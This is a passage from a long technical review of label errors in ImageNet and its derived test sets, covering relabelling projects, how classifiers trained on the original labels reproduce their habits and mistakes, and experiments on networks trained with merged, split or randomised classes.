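Volkov and colleagues also list the numbers behind the earlier estimates. Once the denominators are visible, much of the disagreement looks less mysterious.

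| Relabelling | Images in the count | Images with several labels | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northcutt and colleagues | 5,440 that an algorithm flagged | 597 | 11.0% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 50,000, half of them unseen by annotators | 7,443 | 14.9% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 20,000 | 3,657 | 18.3% |
| Tsipras and colleagues | 10,000 | 2,156 | 21.6% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 50,000 | 16,666 | 33.3% |

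The 11.0% is not an estimate for ImageNet at all. It is a share of the flagged images, and as a share of the validation set it would be 1.2%. The workers could also name only two classes, so a third object in the picture had no way of being counted. In the ReaL labels, half the images have one label because six models agreed with it, whatever else is in the picture. Among the images that Beyer and colleagues did send to annotators, about 29% had several labels, which is close to ReImageNet's figure. (Those were the harder half, so the match is partly luck.)

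The share of images with several labels also depends on which classes are relabelled. Before ReImageNet, much the same team had relabelled 625 classes, leaving out most wild animals because they are hard to identify. Kisel and colleagues reported in 2026 that 37.9% of those images had several labels. A photograph of a desk is more likely to contain other things on ImageNet's list than a photograph of a frog is.

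The projects also counted labels differently when a picture showed only one object. ReaL gives a picture of a pair of sunglasses both of the duplicate labels, "sunglasses" and "sunglass". ReImageNet's annotators picked one label from each duplicate pair and used it consistently, so the same picture has one label. But ReImageNet adds broader classes automatically, so a picture of a single agaric, a kind of mushroom, has the labels "agaric" and "mushroom". Vasudevan and colleagues instead collapsed classes that overlap or contain one another.

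The share of multi-label images depends on which objects deserve a label and which labels count as different, so these projects had no single true share to measure.

### Tiny cars, toy guns and faces in mirrors

Volkov and colleagues tried two rules for deciding which objects to label. The first was to label every visible object from ImageNet's list. An annotator who zoomed in could find a minivan and its wheels in one photograph of a balloon, and a sock in a photograph of a fountain. Objects like these covered a few dozen pixels and people recognised them only from their surroundings, so the labels came to depend on how hard each annotator looked.

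Volkov and colleagues changed the rule partway through. They now have annotators label the objects that stand out on first viewing, which they elsewhere describe as at least everything a person notices within five seconds. The new rule is more practical but still relies on personal judgement, and they list "which objects to notice" among the remaining differences between annotators. They also attribute their high multi-label share to the original, exhaustive rule, so the 33.3% partly reflects a rule they dropped. The balloon photograph still has "minivan" and "car wheel" among its new labels.

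Annotators also kept asking whether a toy gun is a toy or a gun, and whether a face in a mirror is a face. The researchers avoided choosing by adding marks to the labels. An object that imitates a member of a class, such as a toy or a drawing, gets the class label and the mark "rendition". Anyone who doesn't count toy guns as guns can filter them out later. Every picture in the triceratops class has this mark, because no one has photographed a live triceratops. An object visible only in a mirror or in water gets its usual label and the mark "reflection", as does a television in one photograph of a barbershop.

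A mark of this kind keeps information that a yes-or-no decision would lose, and more datasets could use it, but it works only for boundaries that someone has noticed. The team introduced these marks after annotation had started, which is one reason the annotators had to go back over finished images. The marks also help less with tiny objects, since someone still has to decide which ones to look for.

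Volkov and colleagues also tried marking objects as "dominant" if a viewer notices them immediately. An image can have any number of dominant objects. Size is a poor guide to which objects are dominant, since a small hockey puck is dominant in one picture and a large lens cap is not in another. So far, only 668 of the 16,666 multi-label images have a dominant object. All the dominant objects share one label in just 323 of those, as a rule of labelling the main object would require. The annotators are still adding marks, so these numbers may rise.

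### When a model disagreed with the annotators

Kisel and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o as a second opinion to try to find out how many mistakes careful annotators still make. From their relabelling of 625 classes, they analysed the images for which the annotators had rejected the original label and GPT-4o had named a valid class but disagreed with the annotators. There were roughly 1,500 such images, about 5% of the total.

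Annotators then looked at each picture again with four unattributed answers in random order: the original label, the new label from the first round, GPT-4o's answer, and the answer of another model, SigLIP 2. They adopted GPT-4o's answer or added it to their own for 52.6% of the images that had received one label in the first round and 49.5% of those that had received several. They also decided that their first-round label had been completely wrong for about half of the single-label images.

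Volkov and colleagues summarise the other half as cases in which the annotators had been right and the model wrong. In the detailed results for single-label images, however, annotators kept a first-round label without adding GPT-4o's answer in only 30.9% of cases. In the remaining sixth or so, they rejected both and chose something else.

The results show that trained people with written definitions can confidently replace one wrong label with another. These were the hardest images in the collection, so we can't infer that half of all the new labels are wrong. Hiding the source of each answer kept the annotators from deferring to a model because it was a model, but a plausible suggestion could still have persuaded them, as Volkov and colleagues acknowledge. They could have measured this effect by mixing in some plausible but wrong answers.

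### Errors in test sets built on ImageNet

Many other test sets use ImageNet's class list with new images. ImageNetV2, for example, repeats the original collection procedure, while ImageNet-Sketch consists of drawings. Relabelling them all by hand would take years, so Volkov and colleagues indirectly estimated the number of bad labels in six of them.

They picked two models that tend to make different mistakes, GPT-5.4 and a version of SigLIP 2, and considered only the images on which both gave the same answer. On ImageNet's own photographs, that shared answer contradicted the new labels 4.74% of the time. On ImageNetV2, it contradicted the published label 11.15% of the time. If the two models are jointly wrong equally often on both sets, the difference must come from bad labels in ImageNetV2:

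$$(0.1115 - 0.0474) \times 6{,}801 \approx 436 \text{ images,}$$

where 6,801 is the number of ImageNetV2 images on which the models agreed. The same calculation gives 293 images for CounterAnimal, a set of animal photographs, and 2,861 for ImageNet-Sketch. Across the six sets, the shared answer contradicted the labels 1.7 to 5.8 times as often as on ImageNet. Volkov and colleagues call the counts lower bounds, and they do leave out every image on which the models disagreed.

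But the counts are lower bounds only if the models make no more shared mistakes on the new photographs than on the old ones. That is doubtful for test sets built to be difficult. The 5.8 comes from ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. For ImageNet-R, a set of artistic and other renditions, the estimate depends entirely on a difference of two percentage points, and Volkov and colleagues found that both models are less accurate on renditions. Models also do worse on ImageNetV2. *Leveraging Human-Machine Interactions for Computer Vision Dataset Quality Enhancement* (2024) calls that drop unexplained, although Beyer and colleagues had already pointed to research that attributed it to a bias in how the images were selected.

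The comparison is also uneven because the shared answer could match any of an image's new labels on ImageNet, but usually had only one label to match on the other sets. If both models predict "desk" for a picture labelled "monitor", the picture may count as mislabelled even though both words are right. The 436 images in ImageNetV2 probably include some cases like this.

The estimate can't distinguish errors caused by ImageNet's class list from errors made by the newer annotators. But a test set that uses the same list also has its overlapping classes and unclear names, even if its photographs are different. The counts are best treated as a reason to check these labels, starting with the images where independent models agree on a different label.

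### Old conventions and new ones

A sceptic could say that relabelling only replaces one set of conventions with another, and the class "black-footed ferret" is good evidence for this view. Only 2% of its validation images show black-footed ferrets, while 80% show domestic ferrets. Kisel and colleagues later renamed the class "domestic ferret", which reduced its error rate from 98% to about 20% without changing any image or label.

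The name "cricket" is as ambiguous as "weasel". One of Luccioni and Rolnick's specialists does not count a katydid as a cricket, but people in Britain call the same insect a bush-cricket, so whether the label is correct depends on the naming convention.

Other corrections fix factual mistakes rather than apply a different convention. ReImageNet's annotators changed one snake's label from "Saharan horned viper" to "sidewinder", two species that have evolved to look almost the same. They traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah, far outside the Saharan horned viper's range. The 12% error rate includes both kinds of change without separating them.

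Volkov and colleagues largely accept the criticism. All their annotators come from Europe, and they note that this may affect how the annotators understood a class such as "abaya", a garment none of them knew well. A shared definition keeps labels consistent, but a mistake in it affects every image in the class. In response, they publish the definitions and guidelines with the labels, invite corrections, and treat the dataset as something that will keep changing. They argue that a benchmark of this size shouldn't be expected to be built in one pass.

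This answer is good but incomplete. Sorting the world into a thousand classes requires conventions, and a written convention is easier to challenge than an unwritten one applied by hurried crowd workers. But the new definitions describe the validation images, which can differ from the training images. For example, "kayak" is the right name for the validation images in the class "canoe", but most of the training images show canoes. Renaming the class to suit one set makes the name less accurate for the other.

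Luccioni and Rolnick argue that relabelling is not enough, because many images show species that are not on the list and need replacing, and because fixing the class definitions would mean rebuilding the dataset. Volkov and colleagues strongly prefer to keep the images and revise the names, so that new results remain comparable with old ones. That is sensible for measuring progress on a familiar benchmark. But it does little for a conservationist who wants a model to recognise the endangered black-footed ferret, because the class would have an accurate name but only one validation photograph of the right animal.

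## Do image classifiers learn the categories or the labelling process?

A classifier's loss is lowest when it predicts the label that the labelling process would produce. For most pictures that label is simply the name of the object, so you can't tell from high accuracy whether a classifier has learned the categories or the labelling process. The difference can show up in pictures with several objects, where the process happened to pick one, and in pictures with a wrong label.

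### Which object gets the label

In 2020, Tsipras and colleagues had annotators choose the main object in each of the 2,156 images where they had found objects from several classes. For 650 of these, most annotators chose an object other than the one in the original label. Models trained on ImageNet still predicted the original label for these 650 images far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random.

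One example is the class "pickelhaube", a spiked German helmet. People often see the military uniform as the main object in these pictures, but the models answer "pickelhaube". Tsipras and colleagues suggest that the models exploit a pattern in the dataset: uniforms are common in pictures from the helmet class, but helmets are rare in pictures from the uniform class. Some invented numbers show how much this could help. Suppose the two classes have equally many training pictures, 90% of the "pickelhaube" pictures show a uniform, and 2% of the "military uniform" pictures show a pickelhaube. Among pictures that show both, the share with the label "pickelhaube" is

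$$\frac{0.90}{0.90 + 0.02} \approx 98\% .$$

A model that recognises both objects perfectly would still lower its loss by answering "pickelhaube" every time. A person who knew the picture came from an image search could make the same guess, since the helmet is the more distinctive search term. So the models had learned something about how pictures got their labels, but they may also have learned to recognise the objects.

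Tsipras and colleagues also looked at pairs of classes that annotators could not tell apart, such as "rifle" and "assault rifle". On some of these pairs, even the best models were less than 40% accurate. None did much better than chance at choosing between the two classes, and newer models were hardly better than older ones. One would expect this if nothing in a picture indicates which search query retrieved it.

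The models did well on other pairs that confused the annotators, probably because the search engines had returned different pictures for the two names. The models may have learned a real difference that untrained people can't see, or only a pattern in the search results. Test pictures from the same searches would give high accuracy either way.

### Scores on the old and new labels

Wrong labels allow a more direct test, because when a picture of a suspension bridge is labelled "pier", a classifier's answer can't match both the picture and the label. Kisel and colleagues in March 2026 and Volkov and colleagues in August sorted validation images by how many new labels each image had and whether the original label was among them. They then scored the same answers against both the original and the new labels.

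Volkov and colleagues' score on the new labels is

$$\mathrm{Acc} = \frac{1}{|I|} \sum_{i \in I} [\,p_i \in L_i^*\,] .$$

Here $I$ is the set of images with at least one valid class, and $p_i$ is the model's answer for image $i$. $L_i^*$ contains the image's new labels and any duplicates of them, such as "notebook" for "laptop". The square bracket equals 1 if the answer is in $L_i^*$ and 0 otherwise. The rule adapts the ReaL accuracy of Beyer and colleagues. In March, Kisel and colleagues had also counted every answer as correct on images with no valid class.

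The table gives the August results for four models. GPT-5.4 is a general-purpose language model that accepts images. SigLIP 2 was trained on images and text from the web, while EfficientNetV2 and EVA-02 were trained on ImageNet's labels.

| Model | Original labels | New labels | Change (points) | New labels, single-label images with a wrong original label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72.54% | 77.64% | +5.10 | 46.11% |
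| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.74% | 88.99% | +2.25 | 42.60% |
| EfficientNetV2 | 87.07% | 88.23% | +1.16 | 36.74% |
| EVA-02 | 91.33% | 91.38% | +0.05 | 35.58% |

On single-label images whose original label was right, EVA-02 scores 96.91% and GPT-5.4 scores 80.92%. Where the original label was wrong, GPT-5.4 is ahead by more than ten points. Kisel and colleagues found the same pattern in March and concluded that the more a model relies on ImageNet's training data, the less it gains from new labels. The supervised models may have learned how ImageNet was labelled, including the mistakes.

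EVA-02 gained less than GPT-5.4 even relative to its room for improvement. It could have gained at most 8.67 points, compared with 27.46 for GPT-5.4, but the new labels removed less than 1% of its errors and 19% of GPT-5.4's. SigLIP 2 and EfficientNetV2 make a fairer comparison because they started within half a point of each other, and SigLIP 2 gained about twice as much.

### Answers on the disputed images

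If supervised models repeat ImageNet's mistakes, they should often give the original label on images where the new labels exclude it. Kisel and colleagues don't report how often this happens, but it can be calculated from their totals. For each model, they give the share of all images it got right by the original labels and the share it got right by both the original and new labels. The difference between these shares can only come from the 2,972 images whose original label the annotators had rejected in favour of another class.

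| Model | Uses ImageNet's training labels | Gave the original label | Gave a new label |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Not known | 38% | 38% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | No | 48% | 34% |
| DINOv3, matched to class names | No | 44% | 36% |
| DINOv3, matched to training images | Yes | 54% | 28% |
| EfficientNetV2 | Yes | 55% | 28% |
| EVA-02 | Yes | 61% | 28% |

EVA-02 gave the rejected label about twice as often as an accepted one. Its overall change was tiny because it lost credit on about 1,800 images and gained it on about 1,770.

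The two DINOv3 rows come closest to a controlled experiment. DINOv3 learns to represent images without using labels. One version compares an image with the text of each class name, and the other finds the 11 most similar ImageNet training images and uses their labels. The version that uses ImageNet's labels gave the rejected label more often and an accepted one less often, although it was the larger network and more accurate overall. The comparison isn't perfect because the networks differ in size, but it would be odd for a larger size to make a network do worse on the new labels.

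Even so, copying can't explain all of the 61%. SigLIP 2 gave the rejected label 48% of the time, probably in part because wrong labels tend to name things that look similar. Some of the new labels were also wrong. On a second look, the annotators threw out about half of their first-round answers on the single-label images. Models that use ImageNet's labels gave the rejected label roughly 6 to 13 percentage points more often than SigLIP 2 did. That gap is a better guide to what they learned from those labels than the full 61%.

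### What the scoring rule adds

The new scoring accepts any valid label, which would raise scores even if every original label were correct. Imagine a model that recognises every object but knows nothing of ImageNet's habits, so it names one of the valid labels at random. In Volkov and colleagues' data, 28,685 images have only the original label, and 15,279 have it among several. The imaginary model would match the original label half the time if there were two valid labels and a third of the time if there were three. Given how many labels multi-label images have, the average is about 39%. Its score on the original labels would be

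$$\frac{28{,}685 + 0.39 \times 15{,}279}{48{,}114} \approx 72\% ,$$

and its score on the new labels would be 100%. It would gain 28 points without recognising anything new. A second model that also knew which valid label ImageNet had chosen would start at 91% and gain only 9 points.

GPT-5.4's score of 72.54% is close to the first model's by coincidence, since GPT-5.4 makes many real errors. Real models also don't choose at random, and many pictures have an obvious main object. Still, Kisel and colleagues' totals imply that EVA-02 gave the original label on at least 87% of the images where that label was one of several valid ones, compared with at most 82% for GPT-4o.

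By the same totals, GPT-4o's 6.0-point gain in March came almost entirely from the rule accepting more answers, although Kisel and colleagues write that language models benefit most from corrected labels. The gain came from images where the original label was one of several valid ones, and from images with no valid class, where every answer counted. GPT-4o gained nothing on the disputed images, where it matched the old and new labels equally often. EVA-02 gained 3.0 points on the first two groups but lost 3.1 on the disputed images. So about half of the six-point difference between the two models' score changes comes from accepting more answers, and half from replacing wrong labels.

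Leniency is a rival explanation only for the claim that supervised models copied *mistakes*. Learning which of several correct labels ImageNet uses also means learning about the labelling process. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* found signs of this across 962 models. As accuracy on the original labels rises, the number of "errors" in which a model named another valid object first increases and then falls. The models first get better at recognising objects, and later also at picking the labelled one.

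Volkov and colleagues tried two stricter tests that accept only one answer. In the first, they used the 323 multi-label images whose dominant objects all share one label. GPT-5.4 gave that label 79.6% of the time and EVA-02 74.3%, although EVA-02 is far ahead on ordinary single-label images. But GPT-5.4 had instructions to name the dominant object, and EVA-02 can't take instructions. Another language model, Qwen3-VL, gave the shared label only 67.8% of the time with the same instructions.

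In the second, they cropped images so that each contained exactly one annotated object. EVA-02 fell from 91.4% to 77.8% and SigLIP 2 from 89.0% to 78.9%, which erased EVA-02's lead. This could mean that EVA-02 had relied on the rest of the scene to predict the label, or that it did worse on crops because it had been trained on whole photographs.

### Class names and suggestions

GPT-5.4 described each image in its own words instead of choosing from a list of classes, and a separate program converted the description to the ImageNet class name closest in meaning. Bad conversions could lower its scores, but they don't seem to explain its gain from the new labels. Kisel and colleagues tried three such programs with GPT-4o, each with two ways of phrasing the class names. The score on the original labels varied from 63.9% to 70.9%, but the gain stayed between 6.5 and 7.7 points. When GPT-4o received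 the full list of classes, it still gained 6.0 points.

The class names themselves may matter more, because the teams had rewritten some of them to fit the validation images, and only models that work with text can benefit from a better name. In a small test on 159 images of the weasel family that an expert had relabelled, for example, GPT-4o's score rose from 64% to 84% with the expert's labels, while EVA-02's rose from 74% to 81%. GPT-4o's lead came entirely from the class that Kisel and colleagues had renamed "domestic ferret", so EVA-02's smaller gain is weaker evidence against it than it looks, even though it had plenty of room to improve. GPT-4o recognised all 65 domestic ferrets but only 5 of the 28 polecats, while EVA-02 recognised 39 ferrets and 23 polecats. GPT-4o seems to have called almost anything ferret-like a ferret, which helped its score because this set had more ferrets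 than polecats.

Suggestions from models may also have swayed the annotators. They saw GPT-4o's answers when they reviewed the disputed images a second time, and its score on the single-label disputed images rose from 34% to 55% after that review. Nobody knows how much of the increase came from annotators being persuaded.

Earlier relabellings help here because their suggested labels came from other models. Volkov and colleagues scored GPT-5.4 and EVA-02 on four of these relabellings. The table covers single-label images on which each project rejected the original label.

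| Relabelling | Images | GPT-5.4 | EVA-02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tsipras and colleagues | 1,327 | 29.3% | 16.4% |
| Beyer and colleagues | 3,583 | 37.5% | 30.5% |
| Shankar and colleagues | 388 | 63.7% | 60.8% |
| Northcutt and colleagues | 1,398 | 57.3% | 56.3% |
| Volkov and colleagues | 2,763 | 46.1% | 35.6% |

GPT-5.4 leads every time, even on the labels from Tsipras and colleagues. Their suggested labels came from models trained on ImageNet, so any bias in them should have favoured EVA-02. The lead varies from 1 to 13 points, and the small leads could be due to chance. They are still notable because EVA-02 is far ahead on the images where those projects kept the original label.

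EVA-02's overall change of 0.05 points is much less stable. Its score falls from 90.8% to 84.7% on Tsipras and colleagues' labels, and rises from 90.7% to 96.3% on Shankar and colleagues' labels. There is good evidence that supervised models learn labelling habits, but no single number measures how much they learn them.

### How many mistakes are real?

If the original labels are unreliable, some of a model's apparent mistakes must be correct answers. Vasudevan and colleagues checked every apparent mistake that one large classifier made on the 20,000 images Shankar's team had relabelled. They had trained it on about three billion images and then on ImageNet. Before the check, it scored 96.3%, with 676 apparent mistakes.

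A panel of five reviewed them, using the other pictures in each class to decide what belonged in it. They also searched for outside evidence. For example, the model had answered "taxi" for a car whose only sign of being a taxi was its yellow colour. The panel identified the city from a bridge in the background, found pictures of its taxis, and accepted the answer.

The panel found that 298 of the 676 answers were correct, unclear, or given for images with faulty labels. The other 378 were real mistakes. The panel called about 40% of these "major", meaning that a person who understood the classes would find them obviously wrong. One was the answer "jigsaw puzzle" for some pieces of dough. Most of the real mistakes (64%) confused two similar classes. A second model produced 198 answers that nobody had reviewed before, and 92 of those were also correct or involved a problematic label.

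So the original labels had made these models look worse than they were, but the models still gave some answers that were wrong under any labelling convention. But the review could only raise their scores. Vasudevan and colleagues acknowledge that they never examined an image if every model they tested agreed with its wrong label. EVA-02 gave the rejected label on about 1,800 of Kisel and colleagues' 31,250 images. A review of its apparent mistakes would have missed all of these, because checking only disagreements with the labels doesn't reveal errors that a model has learned from them.

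### Recognising more than one object

A model that gives one answer per image may still recognise the other objects in it. Anzaku, Mousavi and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking*, tested 315 models trained on ImageNet for this ability. For an image with three valid labels, for example, they compared the model's three highest-scoring classes with those labels. Because this method supplies the number of labels, it measures what the model can recognise, not how it would perform in practice.

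Objects that often appear together could make this test too easy, since a model that sees a keyboard can guess there is a desk. Anzaku and colleagues therefore cut objects out of ImageNet pictures and pasted two to nine of them onto a black background in random combinations. Many models still ranked several of the objects near the top of their predictions, but some did much better than others. VOLO, for example, came 56th on ordinary ImageNet accuracy but third on the pasted objects.

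The paper's scores are more useful for ranking models than as absolute numbers. Its formula gives credit for every class that a model correctly leaves out, so with 1,000 classes, a model that gave two wrong answers for a picture of two objects would still score 99.6%. The best reported score is 74.5%, so the actual calculation must have been different.

Anzaku and colleagues also compared ImageNet with ImageNetV2, a newer test set on which models do worse. When only one label per image counted as correct, accuracy was about 6 to 14 percentage points lower on ImageNetV2. When any valid label counted, the difference shrank to between 0 and 11 points, and 78 of the models lost less than one point. Much of the apparent drop therefore came from accepting only one label per image, although some models still did clearly worse on ImageNetV2.

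The ten models that did best on the pasted objects had all learned from something richer than one label per image, so single-label training alone may not explain their results. Some had learned from web images with text. VOLO had learned from labels for each small patch of a picture, but those labels came from another network that had been trained only on ImageNet. A picture labelled "ox" doesn't teach a model to name the barn behind it, but other pictures in the training set are labelled "barn", so the dataset contains information about both objects.

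## What do networks learn when classes are merged, split or shuffled on purpose?

It is hard to tell what a network loses by learning from a label like "weasel", because there are no correct labels to compare it against. Experimenters can get around this by starting with clear classes, merging, splitting or shuffling them, and keeping the original labels for comparison.

After changing the classes, researchers can check a network's output and its representations separately. The output is a list of class probabilities. The representation of a picture is the list of numbers that an earlier layer computes from it. ResNet-18, a common image network, reduces each picture to 512 numbers in its last layer before the output. Training compares only the output with the label, so two pictures with the same label can still have quite different representations.

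### Airplanes and dogs under one label

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023), in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs by their position in the class list. This put airplanes with dogs, cars with frogs, birds with horses, cats with ships, and deer with trucks. They trained a ResNet-18 on the five merged labels until it fitted the training set perfectly.

Late in training, the last-layer representations of training pictures with the same label tend to shrink towards a single point, which researchers call neural collapse. In the usual mathematical explanations, the labels alone determine where each representation ends up. There was therefore good reason to expect the difference between airplanes and dogs to vanish when they shared a label.

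Yang and colleagues found five tight clusters, each made up of two smaller ones that matched the original classes. They averaged the squared distance between the representations of every pair of pictures from two original classes, then did the same for pairs within a single class. Airplanes and dogs shared a merged label, so if only the labels mattered, an airplane would be as close to a dog as to another airplane. Airplanes and dogs ended up close together, but airplanes stayed closer to each other. This separation remained after 1,000 passes through the training data. The ten original classes also emerged earlier in training than the five merged ones.

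Yang and colleagues tested how much of the original labelling survived by trying to reconstruct it. They compressed the representations to two dimensions, split each merged class into two clusters, and trained a simple linear classifier to predict the clusters. It was more than 93% accurate on the original ten-class test, about as good as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. The researchers helped the method by specifying two clusters per merged class and matching clusters to class names in whichever way scored best. But this help could not have separated the airplanes from the dogs if the representations had mixed them up.

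They also proved a result for a network with one hidden layer. The data form four clouds of points, and each of two labels covers two clouds. After training, two points from the same cloud have much more similar representations than two points from different clouds with the same label. The proof requires far more dimensions than data points. With the paper's example values, 1,000 points would need more than two billion dimensions, so the theorem shows that this can happen but doesn't guarantee that it happens with photographs.

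The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG, an older design, and its strength varied with the training settings. According to *Investigating the Benefits of Projection Head for Representation Learning* (2024), lower layers can hold features of subclasses that the final layer no longer represents, so examining only the final layer can underestimate what a network has kept.

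### Classes with something in common

Airplanes and dogs have almost no visual features in common, so a network has to recognise both to give the merged label. With more natural categories, it can rely on features the classes share. Yang and colleagues trained another ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes in 20 official groups, using only the group labels. In the vehicle group, the network's representations separated buses, pickup trucks and trains from two-wheelers, but mixed bicycles with motorcycles. The network also mixed crabs with lobsters. When they grouped the 100 classes at random instead, the network separated the classes much better.

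Hong, Cui and colleagues modelled the shortcut mathematically in *Towards Understanding the Effect of Pretraining Label Granularity* (2023) and gave a fuller version of the proof in *Why Fine-grained Labels in Pretraining Benefit Generalization?* (2024). In their model, a picture consists of patches. In an ordinary picture of a cat, some patches contain a feature that all cats share, such as the shape of the ears, and others contain a feature of its breed. A hard picture, such as a close-up of fur, lacks the shared feature and contains distractions.

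A network trained on ordinary pictures labeled only "cat" or "dog" will classify new ordinary pictures almost perfectly. But its error rate on hard pictures stays above a fixed level, however long it trains within practical limits. A network trained with breed labels makes almost no errors on ordinary or hard pictures.

The difference comes from how fast the network learns each feature. If there are $k$ equally common breeds of cat, the shared feature appears in $k$ times as many pictures as the feature of any one breed, so the neurons that detect it grow about $k$ times as fast. Once they are strong enough to predict "cat", the loss is close to zero and there is little left to drive further learning. At that point the responses are roughly

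$$\text{shared feature: } \log d, \qquad \text{feature of one breed: at most } \frac{\log d}{k},$$

where $d$ is the number of dimensions of a patch. The theorem assumes that $k$ grows faster than $\log d$, so for large $d$ the network hardly responds to breeds at all. When the labels are breeds, both features are equally common among the pictures with a given label, and the network learns both at about the same speed.

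This model is deliberately exaggerated, with no hard training pictures, no labelling errors and no resemblance between features. It is consistent with the result for airplanes and dogs, since that merged class had only two members and no shared feature to serve as a shortcut.

To test the effect of coarse labels, Hong and colleagues trained networks on the full ImageNet collection with labels from different levels of the WordNet hierarchy, then trained them further on the usual 1,000 classes. A network that started with 21,843 classes reached 82.5% accuracy, compared with 77.5% for 519 classes and 72.8% for 38. A network trained only on the 1,000 classes reached 77.9%, despite seeing about a tenth as many pictures. The comparison somewhat favours the finest labels, because the 1,000 classes come from the same collection and those labels already distinguish between them.

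Arbitrary groupings are also harder to learn than natural ones. In *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification*, Chen, Ding and colleagues (2019) divided the CIFAR-10 classes into two groups in ten different ways. A network trained on the group labels was 98.42% accurate with the natural grouping, animals and vehicles. The worst of the other groupings separated cats from dogs and cars from trucks. With it, accuracy fell to 93.44%, and the network made about four times as many errors.

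Training on all ten classes and then converting the answers to groups improved every result. The gain ranged from 0.78 points for the grouping into animals and vehicles to 2.78 for the worst grouping. So a network can learn an arbitrary category, but it learns better from labels for the coherent classes within that category.

### Splitting classes by coin toss

Yang and colleagues also split classes instead of merging them. They divided each CIFAR-10 class into two at random, so that half the cats became "cat A" and the rest "cat B". These labels pose the same problem as "laptop" and "notebook", except that the experimenters can be certain that "cat A" and "cat B" mean the same thing.

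Early in training, the representations formed ten clusters, one for each real class. By the end, the network had memorised the label of every training picture, and there were twenty clusters. The two halves of each class were still closer to each other than to other classes. On new pictures, nobody can guess A or B with better than 50% accuracy.

Training a network on meaningless distinctions can also make it worse at meaningful ones. Chen, Ding and colleagues trained a network on the ten CIFAR-10 labels but scored it only on telling animals from vehicles. They then replaced some labels at random with others from the same group, so a cat might be labeled "frog" but never "truck".

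| Training labels | Accuracy at animal or vehicle |
|---|---|
| Ten classes, none randomised | 99.20% |
| Ten classes, 1% randomised | 98.94% |
| Ten classes, 3% randomised | 98.55% |
| Two groups only | 98.42% |
| Ten classes, 10% randomised | 98.12% |
| Ten classes, 30% randomised | 97.72% |

Every training label was still correct about whether a picture showed an animal or a vehicle, but somewhere between 3% and 10% randomisation, detailed labels became worse than labels with no detail. The differences are small (0.7 points is 70 pictures in a test set of 10,000), but they move steadily in one direction.

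Hong and colleagues found a similar pattern with iNaturalist 2021, a collection of wildlife photographs. They tried several kinds of finer label in the first stage of training networks to sort the pictures into 11 broad groups. Classes assigned at random gave the worst results. Clusters that an algorithm found within each of the 11 groups worked better than clusters that could cut across groups. The biological hierarchy worked best once it had more than about a hundred classes, but it began to help less beyond roughly a thousand. The error was very high when each picture had its own class, which a network could distinguish from the others only by accidental details.

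### Memorising shuffled labels

If the labels have no connection to the pictures at all, the training set leaves the answer for every new picture open. Attri and Guth (2026), in *Memorization in image classification*, gave the CIFAR-10 training pictures random labels and trained 20 networks on the same ones. The networks differed only in their random starting weights. They measured disagreement with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

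$$\mathrm{JSD} = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{M} \sum_{m=1}^{M} H(p_m) .$$

Here $p_m$ is the prediction of network $m$, $M$ is the number of networks, $\bar p$ is their average prediction, and $H$ is entropy. The divergence is zero when all the networks give the same probabilities. With ten classes, it can reach 2.30 nats if each network is certain of one class and the networks' answers are spread evenly over all ten.

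The networks converged on almost the same predictions for the training pictures, but on new pictures they became more confident and disagreed more as training went on. Across different starting weights, the predicted label for a given new picture was equally likely to be any of the ten. Assigning 10% to every class would have minimized the expected loss. No single network came close to that, but the average of enough networks would. Networks trained on the true labels disagreed little.

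This suggests an easy check for real datasets. If networks with different starting weights agree on the training pictures for two classes but confidently disagree on new ones, they may have memorised a boundary that isn't in the pictures. The check would miss a consistent labelling habit, such as calling every domestic ferret a black-footed ferret, because all the networks would learn it. It would also flag some boundaries that are real but difficult.

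Attri and Guth found that the more pictures there are in a dataset, the fewer times a network must see each one to memorise its random label. Their fitted formula gives about 59 passes to learn 95% of the labels for 3,125 pictures, and 36 for 50,000. Memorising is therefore not quite like filling in a lookup table, where the number of passes wouldn't depend on how many other pictures there are. Attri and Guth do not know why the number falls, and it also fell with pictures made of random pixels.

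When experimenters shuffle only some of the labels, networks keep more information about the true classes than their answers show. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, gave each training label a fixed probability of being replaced by a random one and trained networks for a long time. They then built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of one layer. For each label, the probe finds the main directions in which the activations for that label's training pictures vary. It then assigns a new picture to the label whose directions best fit the picture's activations.

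When 80% of the labels are redrawn at random, about 72% change, because some draws return the original label. A network trained on handwritten digits with these labels was 34% accurate on new digits. A probe on its later layers was more than 80% accurate, even though it was built from the same corrupted labels. On pictures of clothing, the network was 25% accurate and the probe about 75%.

About 28% of the training pictures labelled "7" are sevens, while each other digit makes up only about 8%. A method that pools many pictures can therefore pick out the most common digit, but a network that fits every label individually also fits the errors. Stopping training early worked at least as well on the digits, with more than 90% accuracy even at the 80% setting. So the network had learned to recognise digits before it memorised the wrong labels, and it kept much of what it had learned afterwards.

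The evidence is weaker when every label is random. In that case, Ketha and Ramaswamy built the probe with the true labels, and its accuracy was 95% on digits, 69% on clothing and 4% on CIFAR-100, where chance is 1%. But digits are easy to tell apart from their pixels alone, so a network could score well on them just by preserving information already in the image.

Maennel, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (*What Do Neural Networks Learn When Trained With Random Labels?*, 2020) give better evidence that networks learn something useful from random labels. They showed that the weights of a network trained this way line up with the main directions of variation in the pictures. Networks trained first on random labels then learned a new dataset faster than networks starting from scratch. Because the labels were random, what the networks had learned must have come from the pictures.

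### Invented words

A related problem arises in language models when one word has several meanings. In *Compact Language, Complex Model Shifts*, Regneri, Scheller and Laue (2026) created such words and trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on recipes or children's stories. Some invented words were ambiguous because they replaced two unrelated words, such as "structalade" for "structure" and "marmalade". Others were over-general because they replaced two similar words, such as "papango" for "mango" and "papaya".

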